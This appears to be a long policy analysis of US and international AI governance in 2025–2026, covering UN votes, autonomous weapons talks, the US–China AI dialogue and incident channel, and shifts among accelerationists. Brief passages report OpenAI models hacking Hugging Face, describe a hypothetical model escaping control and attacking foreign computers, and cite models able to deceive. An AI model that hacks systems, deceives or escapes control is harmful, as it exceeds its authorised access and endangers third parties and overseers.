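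The Assembly approved the panel by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting against it. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and Ukraine objected to a Russian nominee whom it linked to a state-owned bank. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China, according to the Associated Press report in Newsday.

The panel cannot regulate anything. Its members serve for three years and write an annual report on existing research. Voting against it gave Washington no extra protection from a future treaty and lost it some goodwill among the countries that had voted for the panel. The best argument for voting no is that scientific panels can lead to treaties. The UN's climate panel published its first report in 1990, and governments signed the climate convention two years later. Kratsios often mentions climate and AI risk together, which suggests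 that he has this history in mind. But the climate panel's reports didn't bind anyone, and each government decided for itself whether to join the treaties that followed.

### New Delhi and the first UN dialogue

India hosted the next summit in the Bletchley series a few days after that vote. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026), he repeated, "We totally reject global governance of AI", and said governance had to be local because it should serve the needs of particular people. He thought the summits' change of theme, from safety to action to impact, might be little more than cosmetic. He said many international forums, including the UN dialogue, still had "a general atmosphere of fear". In his view, fear had held back nuclear power for decades, and he didn't want it to do the same to AI.

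He also accepted some regulation at home, saying that policies to safeguard the public interest were necessary to earn people's trust and that rules for particular uses and industries would work best. The rest of the speech largely promoted American AI to other countries. He announced loans to help poorer countries import it, a programme to bring their national technology companies into American-built systems, and a "Tech Prosperity Corps" of Peace Corps volunteers with technical skills.

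The United States then signed the summit's declaration, as did China. Fortune (2026) counted 88 countries and international organisations as signatories, and called the week "thinner on binding commitments" than on investment. According to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026), the signatories endorsed "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" and some voluntary projects, including one to pool research capacity, but made no concrete commitments.

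The United States refused to sign the Paris statement but signed the one in New Delhi, and it is hard to find a principle that explains the difference. Both statements were non-binding and mentioned safety, and China signed both. Kratsios had just told countries not to join international efforts that were "purely symbolic", which fairly describes the New Delhi declaration. The reasons were most likely commercial and diplomatic. India was a large potential customer and had put growth at the centre of the summit, and refusing to sign would have embarrassed the host in front of the governments Kratsios was asking to buy American.

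In June, Jacob Helberg of the State Department stated the policy more carefully, saying that the administration opposed working with international bodies on AI frameworks but was still talking to allies about coordinated responses to some security threats (Nextgov, *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’*, 2026). That month the G7, a group of rich democracies that includes the United States, brought the heads of frontier AI companies into its leaders' meeting in France (Brookings, 2026).

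The first UN dialogue followed in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Of the UN's 193 members, 163 sent delegations, and more than 60 ministers attended. It is unclear whether or how the United States took part. The discussion was less fearful than Kratsios had predicted. The recurring themes in the chairs' summary were unequal access to AI, infrastructure, human rights and the protection of children, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026). People worried about losing control of advanced AI could reasonably object that the meeting gave that risk too little attention.

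### Trump in Shenzhen

On 19 November 2026, Trump told the leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) forum in Shenzhen, China, that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed very careful management. He added, "we oppose any form of robust regulation or anything to control and stifle SI". His administration calls AI "SI", for super intelligence.

That wording comes from a Bloomberg story in Business Standard, *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026), and from IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which took it from the White House press pool. CBS News' *Trump and Xi speak at APEC summit ahead of rare joint meeting* (2026) and ABC News' *Trump teases meeting with Putin and Xi, rejects AI regulation* (2026) instead quote Trump as opposing "globalist regulation", and the Associated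 Press's *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics* (Castillo and Kurtenbach, 2026) also has "globalist".

The difference matters because an American law could be called "robust" but hardly "globalist." "Globalist" fits the occasion better, since Trump was addressing twenty other governments, and it is easier to mishear. The quotation is therefore good evidence that he opposes international rules, but it doesn't show much about what he would accept from Congress. ABC News adds that he has repeatedly said current American laws go far enough.

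Days earlier, his own government had written a rule under which the Commerce Department would require data-centre operators in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil to get an American licence before exporting advanced chips to customers there. The aim was to stop China from using American processors offshore. The administration is willing to impose its own rules on companies in other countries, so its objection is evidently to international rules that others help to write.

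Xi called at the same gathering for China and the United States to coordinate on AI security risks and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). China said Trump also favoured cooperation when the two met that day.

### Autonomous weapons in Geneva

While Trump was in Shenzhen, American diplomats were in Geneva helping to prevent a treaty on autonomous weapons, which find and attack targets without further human intervention. The talks were held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, through which 128 states restrict weapons they consider excessively cruel or indiscriminate. Its members act by consensus, so a single government can block a decision.

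A senior diplomat told Reuters in September that the American position had hardened over the previous six months. *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) cites diplomats who described late American and Russian changes to the draft text and formal approaches from Washington to at least six countries. The United States wanted something closer to guidelines and argued that international humanitarian law, which requires armies to distinguish soldiers from civilians, already covers autonomous weapons. Russia, India and Turkey took the same side.

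Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama pushed for a binding treaty. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 governments at the conference that supported or were open to negotiating one. The group's director said in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) that only about a dozen countries oppose the idea.

The talks ended just before 5 a.m. on 21 November. A group of government experts will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an "instrument" rather than negotiating a treaty, and states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to both the United States and Russia. The Guardian's account, as relayed in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), attributes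 the final breakdown to Russia. Either country could have blocked a binding mandate alone, so Russia's opposition meant the United States did not need to use its own veto.

Accelerationists bear little responsibility for this. American diplomats had already rejected a binding treaty at the same forum in December 2021, under Biden, and proposed a voluntary code of conduct instead. Military planners had opposed a binding treaty for years because they wanted to keep their options open.

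The legal argument is also weaker than it sounds. In 1995, the same convention banned lasers designed to blind people, although humanitarian law already applied to lasers, and the United States joined that ban in 2009. Governments write specific rules because general ones leave room for argument, and they are arguing about whether a machine can make the judgements that humanitarian law requires.

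### Five different objections

American officials have run several objections together, and they justify different policies.

Vance relied most on the argument that regulation is costly, and Kratsios added in New Delhi that a focus on speculative risks entrenches big companies and shuts out poorer countries. Cost can be a good argument against a particular law, but it can't explain why the United States refused to sign the Paris statement or voted against the scientific panel, because neither would have cost developers anything.

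Sovereignty is the main argument at the UN. A government uses its sovereignty when it signs a treaty, and it can usually leave, so the argument works best against bodies that could impose rules on a state without its consent. Neither the panel nor the dialogue can do that. Kratsios also promises sovereignty to countries that buy American AI ("They build it; it's yours"). That promise is harder to believe when the US government can decide who else may use the chips.

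Vance, Lutnick and Kratsios all suggested that governments use safety as a pretext for controlling speech. Some governments do, and many UN members jail their critics, so American officials have good reason to be wary of global rules on misinformation. But limits on computing power and tests of whether a model helps make a pathogen have almost nothing to do with speech.

The AI Action Plan made it an explicit aim to counter Chinese influence over AI rules in international bodies. This aim is the most direct link between the race with China and the US turn away from multilateral safety talks.

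Officials in multilateral settings have raised the prospect of Chinese cheating much less than people do when discussing a treaty with Beijing. Kratsios never raises it in the New Delhi speech, and the American argument reported from Geneva was about existing law. Cheating would have been a natural objection in Geneva, because a software update might turn a remotely piloted drone into an autonomous one, and inspectors would struggle to notice.

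Part of the reason is that most of these instruments contain no commitments that a country could break. Dodge and Hochberg do apply the cheating argument to global governance, but they combine it with the fear of Chinese influence, which calls for a different response. If China would ignore the rules, the United States needs inspections or should stay out. But China would have less need to break rules it had shaped to suit itself, and the obvious response to that risk is to join the talks and help write the rules.

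### Whether absence lets China write the rules

China has offered an alternative to the institutions the United States distrusts. In July 2025, three days after the White House published its Action Plan, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization and a plan for global AI governance at a conference in Shanghai. A year later, Xi Jinping called for shared rules and technical standards at the same conference. Dodge and Hochberg expect the organization to challenge the British and American testing institutes and to give Beijing a structure in which it sets the rules.

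CSIS argues that China sees governance through the UN as a chance to weaken American leadership and gain influence, especially as the United States withdraws. The February vote partly supports this. China voted with the 117-country majority and asked the new panel to treat help for countries with less AI capacity as a core issue. That request was easy for developing countries to like, and the American delegation, which had just tried to stop the panel, was badly placed to compete for their support.

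Accelerationists answer that supplying products to other countries matters more than attending meetings. Kratsios's loans, technical volunteers and partnerships offer poorer countries much the same help as the Chinese organisation does, and come with better chips. Attending would not guarantee influence either, because the United States has only one of the 193 votes in the Assembly. The Chinese organisation can bind only its members.

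This is a sensible answer to the fear that China will soon control what American laboratories may build, but it does less for companies that sell abroad. Kratsios said that more than three quarters of the billion people using the leading American AI platforms live outside the United States. Their governments will decide how a model must handle personal data, what tests it has to pass and which technical standards government buyers will accept. Sriram Krishnan defined winning the race as having most of the world use American AI. By that definition, those decisions matter a good deal, and China can influence them without slowing AI training in the United States.

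The hawks' own account of the Chinese organisation also supports more American involvement in at least one area, testing. If Beijing wants to displace the Western testing institutes, a strong network of them is the natural defence. Other governments could use its results to judge both Chinese and American models. Dodge and Hochberg would rather rely on export controls, and call multilateral AI frameworks "a diversion at best". But export controls only deny China hardware. They don't help a health ministry in Kenya, which belongs to the network, find out whether a cheap model it has downloaded is safe to use.

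## What the United States and China have agreed on AI

The United States and China have no binding agreement on AI. They have agreed to hold talks, to warn each other about incidents and to keep people in charge of some military decisions. The Biden administration made the first of these commitments. The Trump administration made most of them in 2026, the same year it voted against a UN panel of AI scientists and resisted a treaty on autonomous weapons.

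### Biden's two steps

Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to official talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023, and the talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. American officials raised China's misuse of AI, while Chinese officials complained about American restrictions on their AI industry, which the White House had already said it would not negotiate. The two sides issued no joint statement and did not meet for a second round while Biden was in office.

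Six months later, on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting, so China accepted it. The United States had made the same commitment alone in 2022, and one of its arms control officials had publicly asked China and Russia to match it.

The promise probably required little of either country, since neither is known to have planned to let a machine decide whether to use nuclear weapons. It also doesn't cover the systems that warn of incoming missiles, where AI could do a great deal of harm. A president who has ten minutes to respond and trusts a mistaken program is still "in control" under the Lima statement. Neither government offered the other a way to check that it was keeping the promise.

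### From silence to a summit

The two governments held no AI talks in 2025. When Trump met Xi in Busan, South Korea, that October, they mainly discussed trade, though Xi named AI as one area where the countries could cooperate.

In spring 2026, American politicians still risked criticism for discussing AI safety with Chinese experts in public. Conservatives attacked Senator Bernie Sanders for his panel with two Chinese scientists. At about the same time, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned against letting another nation set the global standard. Shortly afterward, the press reported that he would lead official talks with Beijing.

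Sanders hoped the United States and China would restrain AI together, while Bessent wanted American standards to prevail. But Sanders's critics had objected to the contact itself as well as to his aims, and Bessent was about to have much more contact than Sanders.

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the two governments' accounts and found that Washington emphasized deals while Beijing emphasized a doctrine. Specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* considered the new channels for consultation promising but uncertain. Trump and Xi evidently reached some understanding on AI, because by July China's foreign ministry was offering to carry out their "important consensus" on it, according to Li (2026), in *Foreign Ministry: China is willing to work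 with the US*.

On 21 July, Reuters reported plans for a formal AI dialogue. Asia Times (2026) expected the September summit to deal mainly with the risks of frontier models and the protection of intellectual property. American companies had a direct interest in intellectual property because they had accused Chinese developers of training on their models' answers. Neither government mentioned intellectual property in the AI terms they published in September.

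### The terms of September 2026

Bessent met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York a few days before the summit and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that China's commerce ministry called the meeting the countries' first dialogue on AI. It was the first of Trump's presidency, but the two countries had held earlier AI talks in Geneva.

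On the morning of 24 September, before meeting Xi, Trump ruled out going further. In a post that Roytburg quotes, he wrote that super intelligence, his name for AI, would be a big topic, but that he wanted no change and that China took the same view. "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" he added, apparently meaning that the Justice Department could deal with any problems under existing law. Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

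A few hours later, standing beside Trump, Xi said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. Xi sounded more cautious than Trump, but he didn't ask for a limit on development in that remark. Trump may well have described China's position correctly.

The US and Chinese governments published separate texts on 26 September. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American fact sheet, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese version.

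| | White House | Xinhua |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | The same, with "AI" for "SI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | The same, with "AI" for "SI" |
| What to call the technology | Both leaders agreed on "super intelligence" | No agreement on a name listed |

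The two versions match closely, which suggests that officials had negotiated the wording. The main difference is the term for AI. According to the White House, Xi had agreed to say "super intelligence", but Chinese state media and China's foreign ministry kept using "artificial intelligence". Trump prefers his term because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound "fake". He uses it for AI in general, so for now both governments appear to mean the same thing. If anyone took "super intelligence" in its usual sense, a dialogue on that alone would leave out most of today's models.

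In both versions, the dialogue's only purpose is to "exchange views". The governments don't have to reach a decision, publish anything or change a policy. Michael Kratsios wanted the dialogue to stay that limited. "International dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance," he wrote in a post quoted by Stan (2026) in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.

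A foreign reporter in Beijing asked whether China had given up its long-standing call for broad multilateral rules, since the new arrangement looked more like the narrow American idea of security talks and alerts. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that China was willing to talk to the United States but still wanted the UN to be the main channel, according to Sputnik's *China's Foreign Ministry on the China–US AI dialogue mechanism* (2026). He didn't dispute the reporter's description, and Washington seems to have got at least the form of arrangement it wanted.

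### What counts as an incident

Neither government has defined an AI incident. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. By mid-November, the two governments still had not said who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

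A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union shows what a fuller text might contain. It listed the events each side had to report, specifically enough for an officer on duty to know when to send a message. Each country promised to tell the other at once about any accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. They also promised to report unidentified objects on their missile-warning systems if these could create a risk of nuclear war, and to announce missile launches that would leave their own territory in the other's direction.

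An equivalent list for AI would be harder to write. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, including many Chinese ones. The September terms did not make clear whether Washington should report such an incident to Beijing. A narrow definition of a reportable incident might miss the early signs of a serious accident, while a broad one would require each government to tell its rival about every embarrassing failure at its own laboratories.

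The channel is more useful for accidents than for deliberate attacks, because a government that was breaking in on purpose would have no reason to call. If an American company lost control of a model and the model began breaking into Chinese computers, the US government would want China to know that this was not an act of war.

A direct line between governments doesn't guarantee that anyone will answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart, although their ministries had agreed to set up a direct telephone link in 2008. At the Washington summit, the two militaries promised to finish a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, but cited analysts who thought the new working groups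 could help stop disputes from escalating.

### Bessent's speech

Bessent described somewhat broader aims for the dialogue on 10 November, at a dinner of the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said it should protect both countries from shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. According to Sputnik's *US Treasury secretary: US and China begin new round of AI dialogue* (2026), he said the talks had begun on Trump's instructions.

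He also told his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries, whose interests would not always coincide. At the same dinner, China's ambassador, Xie Feng, asked both sides to put cooperation first and manage their differences, as Phoenix's *Bessent: US to focus on "super intelligence" with China at Shenzhen* (2026) reported.

Sharing test methods would go further than anything in the September terms. It would also put Bessent in the odd position of explaining good practice that his own government does not require. Trump's June 2026 order makes testing before release voluntary, while China requires security assessments for many public AI services. Sharing methods also carries some risk for the United States, since a detailed account of how American testers look for dangerous abilities could reveal what they have found.

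### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the same day Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders he opposed regulation that would stifle AI. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the two held hands and hugged briefly, but that their disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved.

The main result on AI became public the next day, when Bessent gave an interview to CNBC. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, has him describing the understanding in three ways:

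- People "should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes.
- AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".
- "No major military operation should be launched without a human being involved."

These rules are quite different. The first would cover a drone choosing a single target. Under the third, a commander could approve an operation in the morning and let the drones choose every target for the rest of the day. Most of the disputed military uses of AI would be covered by the first rule but allowed under the third.

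The Lima statement was narrower than the Shenzhen understanding but firmer, because both governments published it in matching terms. The latter rests largely on Bessent's account of a private conversation. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that more than a week later neither side had explained how it would work. That same week, American diplomats in Geneva opposed a binding treaty on autonomous weapons that could have turned at least part of the understanding into law.

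BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the two leaders agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for managing AI safety. The phrase does not appear in the terms that either government published in September or in the remarks from Bessent that Reuters reported after Shenzhen. BigGo Finance also reported that the leaders had agreed to maintain their trade truce, whereas Reuters wrote that the truce's fate would probably be settled at their next meeting. Reuters mentioned unnamed "other safeguards" alongside human involvement, so "minimum guardrails" may be a loose description of the military understanding. The phrase is weak evidence of a separate agreement on safety rules.

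It is also unclear whether the promised November round took place. On 17 November the talks were still due. Reuters' report after the Shenzhen summit doesn't mention a separate meeting of officials, and neither government appears to have announced one by early December. In September, the South Korean news agency Yonhap had suggested, in a story carried by The Korea Times, that the "next exchange" simply meant the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen. Trump said that he and Xi had discussed superintelligence there. If that conversation between the presidents was the exchange, the governments kept their promise, but there is no known discussion of testing methods.

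Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, their fourth meeting of the year. The unfinished business Reuters listed for Miami is the trade truce and tariff cuts on some $30 billion of goods in each direction. Neither government has announced an AI agreement for the summit, and Washington has asked the G20 not to govern AI.

### How far the two arguments explain the result

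The result looks acceptable to someone who agrees with both accelerationist arguments, because no American company has to slow down and China has made no promise about development that it could break to get ahead.

Trump gave American leadership as his reason for refusing new guardrails, which is direct evidence that the first argument influenced him. After Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC that the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks.

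The argument about cheating is harder to find in the negotiations. Of the promises, it applies best to the understanding on military AI, because an outsider can't tell whether an officer really considered a strike or only pressed a button after a program chose it. Dodge and Hochberg's warnings about Chinese promises would fully apply to this promise. Yet Bessent presented the understanding as one of the main achievements of the trip and said that competition would not affect it.

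He may have thought that little was at stake. If American commanders want to keep people in charge anyway, the United States gives up nothing by promising to do so and loses little if China doesn't keep its promise. He could therefore distrust China and still agree, though the same distrust would be a reason to refuse a deal that required major concessions.

Accelerationist beliefs can't be the whole reason that the agreements are thin. Biden's officials worried openly about catastrophic risk and still got only one day of talks and one sentence about nuclear weapons. Trump's team got a standing dialogue, an alert channel and a broader but vaguer promise about military force. Rivalry over chips held back both administrations, and Xi is not known to have offered either of them a limit on frontier models. Trump would probably have refused one, but the public record doesn't show that anyone proposed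 one to him.

Others, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, proposed more. The day before the summit, Amodei told the UN Security Council that countries should start with small agreements that all could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to verify each other's commitments, and then create a global alert system. The United States and China took up a two-country version of the alert system but left out the first two steps.

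### Trade, fear and the timing

Trade diplomacy can explain much of this. The Treasury led the talks for the United States, and a vice premier who handles trade led them for China. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described their September exchange as part of consultations on economic and trade issues. The summit also produced a framework for tariff cuts, and China planned to import at least 10 million tonnes of American coal a year in 2027 and 2028. Two leaders who want a friendly summit need things to announce, and an AI dialogue requires few concessions. China also had a commercial reason to keep talking, because looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests.

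But the Commerce Department tightened the chip rules three days before the Shenzhen meeting, which would be strange timing if Washington had been using AI talks mainly to please Beijing. Trade also doesn't explain why the governments chose an alert channel, since a joint research fund or a conference would have worked as well if they only wanted something to announce.

Fear of an accident explains that choice better. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) attributed AI's place at the top of the September agenda to concern about catastrophic risks. In the week of the summit, OpenAI called on governments to create secure channels to share national security concerns about AI. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell, said in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that "both sides have an interest in avoiding a catastrophe",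 but that aggressive joint action is hard because both also value AI for global competition.

The September warnings didn't start the dialogue. Reuters had reported plans for it in July, and Bessent's expected role had been in the news since spring. The warnings may still have made the talks more prominent and helped Bessent win support for an alert channel.

Chinese state media and commentators, according to Asia Times, said instead that Washington had asked for talks because it feared losing the AI race, especially after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. The fear is real, since American officials talk about it constantly. But nothing in the September terms would slow a Chinese developer, and a government trying to use talks to protect its lead would have insisted on terms about copying and theft.

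Trade probably explains most of the timing of what the United States and China have agreed, and fear of accidents probably explains most of the content. What happens in Miami may help to separate these two motives. If the tariff truce collapsed but officials kept meeting about AI, that would suggest the two governments value the warnings for their own sake.

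## Who has changed position since 2025, and why

In May 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told Senator Ted Cruz that it would be "disastrous" to require AI companies to get government approval in advance. By 30 November 2026 Altman was calling for shared limits on how intelligent AI may become. David Sacks changed jobs over the same eighteen months but kept nearly all of his views.

The heads of the AI companies have changed position the most. Trump has become less dismissive of the dangers but not much keener on rules, and most other accelerationists in politics have barely moved. This comparison gives more weight to changes that people explain, and the most weight to changes they act on against their own interests, because people in politics and business often change their tone or tactics without changing their minds.

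### David Sacks

In August 2025 Sacks declared the "doomer" narratives wrong. Fortune (2025) reported that he expected a division of labour, in which general models provided a baseline and start-ups built specialised products on top of them. That October he accused Anthropic of running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He and his podcast co-hosts also attacked Anthropic that autumn, but they repeatedly agreed that AI posed a real risk to human survival.

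In August 2026, David Sacks said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted a "DMV for AI", referring to the offices that issue American driving licences. Kahn (2026) replied in *David Sacks accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei of trying to create a DMV* that licensing doesn't always lead to regulatory capture and that many regulated industries thrive.

Sacks seemed to give some ground in September. Amodei called for a slowdown on the 12th, and by the next day Sacks had told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead with one. He wrote that they were the frontier, so they could avoid superintelligence if they would "agree not to build it". But he rejected the government help they wanted. Constantin reported that he told them they were asking to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". Talking Points Memo's *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability* also quotes him: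 "Stop pretending you need a regulatory approval process that supersedes product liability."

This is hard to reconcile with Sacks's warnings about China, because a voluntary delay would give Chinese developers as much time as a compulsory one. Either he objected more to government control than to lost time, or he didn't expect the companies to slow down. His remarks three days later fit the second explanation better. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that Sacks suggested a researcher's resignation from Anthropic, which had sparked the new push for AI rules, was "orchestrated".

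Sacks's faith in liability has some support among his critics. Josh Marshall of Talking Points Memo, who plainly dislikes him, called liability a key issue because large technology companies have long left other people to bear the costs of their products. European law is also moving toward liability. Constantin noted that from 9 December 2026 the European Union will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability, so an injured person need not prove the maker was careless. American courts haven't settled when software counts as a product, so a serious liability policy would probably need a new American law.

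By the end of November Sacks was accusing Amodei of regulatory capture again. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that he described the costs of Amodei's plan as "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and wrote that the plan would not work for the many small custom models businesses use. He also objected to a proposed cutoff of 10<sup>25</sup> training operations, about a hundredth of what leading models use, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*.

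The cutoff is low for a rule about frontier models, but it wouldn't apply to many small companies. An H100 chip doing 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second would take about 7 million hours to reach it and cost roughly $14 million at $2 an hour. DeepSeek's R1 took less than half as much computation. Most businesses adapt a model that someone else has trained, so Sacks's objection would be strong only if the law counted the original training towards the adapted model's total. Congress could avoid that problem by counting only new training, or it could raise the cutoff.

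Sacks still expects many small developers to build on a few general models, as he did in 2025, and he still thinks large companies want rules in order to hurt those developers. The main change is that he left the White House staff in March and now advises the president from outside it, but his tone hasn't softened.

### Trump

Trump's statements and decisions in 2026 don't form a steady movement towards regulation.

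| Date | What Trump said or did |
|---|---|
| 21 May | Called off the signing of an order on voluntary testing |
| 2 June | Signed a version with a shorter review |
| 14 September | Called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" |
| 24 September | Ruled out new guardrails before meeting Xi |
| 29 September | His White House hosted AI companies as they signed a voluntary accord |
| 4 October | Announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force" |
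| Early November | Said "I don't mind guardrails", if they did not leave the US far behind China |
| 19 November | Told Asia-Pacific leaders that AI had "bad elements" but that he opposed regulation that would stifle it |

The Associated Press reported the "hoax" remark, the Washington Examiner reported the task force, and Reuters reported the remark about guardrails. In about nine weeks, Trump went from denying the worst danger to accepting that AI has dangers someone must manage. He never said his September remark was wrong, and "bad elements" could mean fraud or hacking as easily as the end of humanity.

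His actions also changed modestly. He put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of the task force, which suggests that he was thinking more about threats to national security than about rules for products. He had called off the May signing, but he hosted the companies' accord. The accord was voluntary, and VandeHei and Allen describe it as a promise to "self-police". But Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says it called for steps similar to his own proposal to put outside evaluators inside companies.

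The condition he attached in November is the same China argument he made in May. He now seems to think some guardrails would meet that condition, though he hasn't said which.

### Those with no clear change

Vice President Vance sounded less certain in a May 2025 interview than in his Paris speech three months earlier, when he mocked "hand-wringing about safety". He told Ross Douthat of The New York Times that he worried about advanced AI. Asked whether the government could pause it, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause as well. He thus treated China's behaviour as an open question, which other accelerationists consider settled. There is no clear sign that he has since gone further. Leicht argued in April 2026 that Vance could still correct course before a presidential campaign because the administration had passed little AI law for him to defend, though he would risk losing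 some technology money.

Sriram Krishnan left the White House in June without publicly withdrawing his claim that imminent AGI had been "effectively proven wrong", so his departure doesn't show that he changed his mind. Cruz's July 2025 vote to remove the ten-year ban on state AI laws seems to have been tactical. The ban was sure to fail by then, and two months later he introduced a bill that would let AI companies apply for exemptions from federal rules.

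Marc Andreessen wrote in a 2023 essay that AI "will not destroy the world, and in fact may save it", and his firm, a16z, still publishes the essay. He is not known to have retracted this, and he and his partner later put $50 million into the super PAC that fights AI regulation. Guillaume Verdon, the physicist behind the Beff Jezos account, is not known to have changed his position either.

Venkatesh Rao (2026) has tried to reconcile accelerationism with slowing down in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*. Rao's phrase "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI" adapts a military saying which means that careful movement saves time by avoiding mistakes. On these grounds, someone who wants powerful AI as soon as possible could accept a delay if the alternative were an accident followed by a ban. Accidents helped turn the public against nuclear power, for example. But few prominent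 accelerationists have taken up the argument.

### Amodei and the other company leaders

Amodei was never an accelerationist in the sense used here, but he has long made part of the accelerationists' case. In January 2025, after DeepSeek released R1, he argued that chip controls could decide whether China would match the United States in powerful AI. He has kept that view. In the summer of 2026, when technology companies defended open-weight models in a public letter, he repeated his warning about authoritarian governments building stronger models than America's (Willison, 2026).

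Amodei's position on domestic rules has changed a lot in a year. In January 2026 he still thought transparency laws were "the right place to start" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). By June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he was comparing slow-moving political institutions to Treebeard from *The Lord of the Rings*.

 That summer he also argued that the government should be able to block models that failed safety tests, as it can with aircraft.

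*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) called for companies to improve their models more slowly. Amodei said a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or to act coherently on their own. He compared studying their risks then to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thought an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the danger, because today's models show what can go wrong.

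He proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators lasting access like that of employees. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law requires it.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

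His November essay outlined a law based on the domestic part. Its five principles are risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that builds better AI, and pacing of frontier AI development as a whole. He still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

VandeHei and Allen report that Anthropic has accepted delays for this, pushing back its release schedule and the first stage of training its next model by six weeks. That is a little under half of the 93-day lead that Raschka measured over the best Chinese model, though later releases may not slip by the full six weeks. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, adds that the company already applies a 14-day version of the speed limit internally.

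Others suspect a commercial motive. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A freeze would benefit Anthropic as the leader. Amodei's plan, which requires a wait before using each new model to build the next, would suit Anthropic less well because it would bind the leader first while rivals kept working towards the same level.

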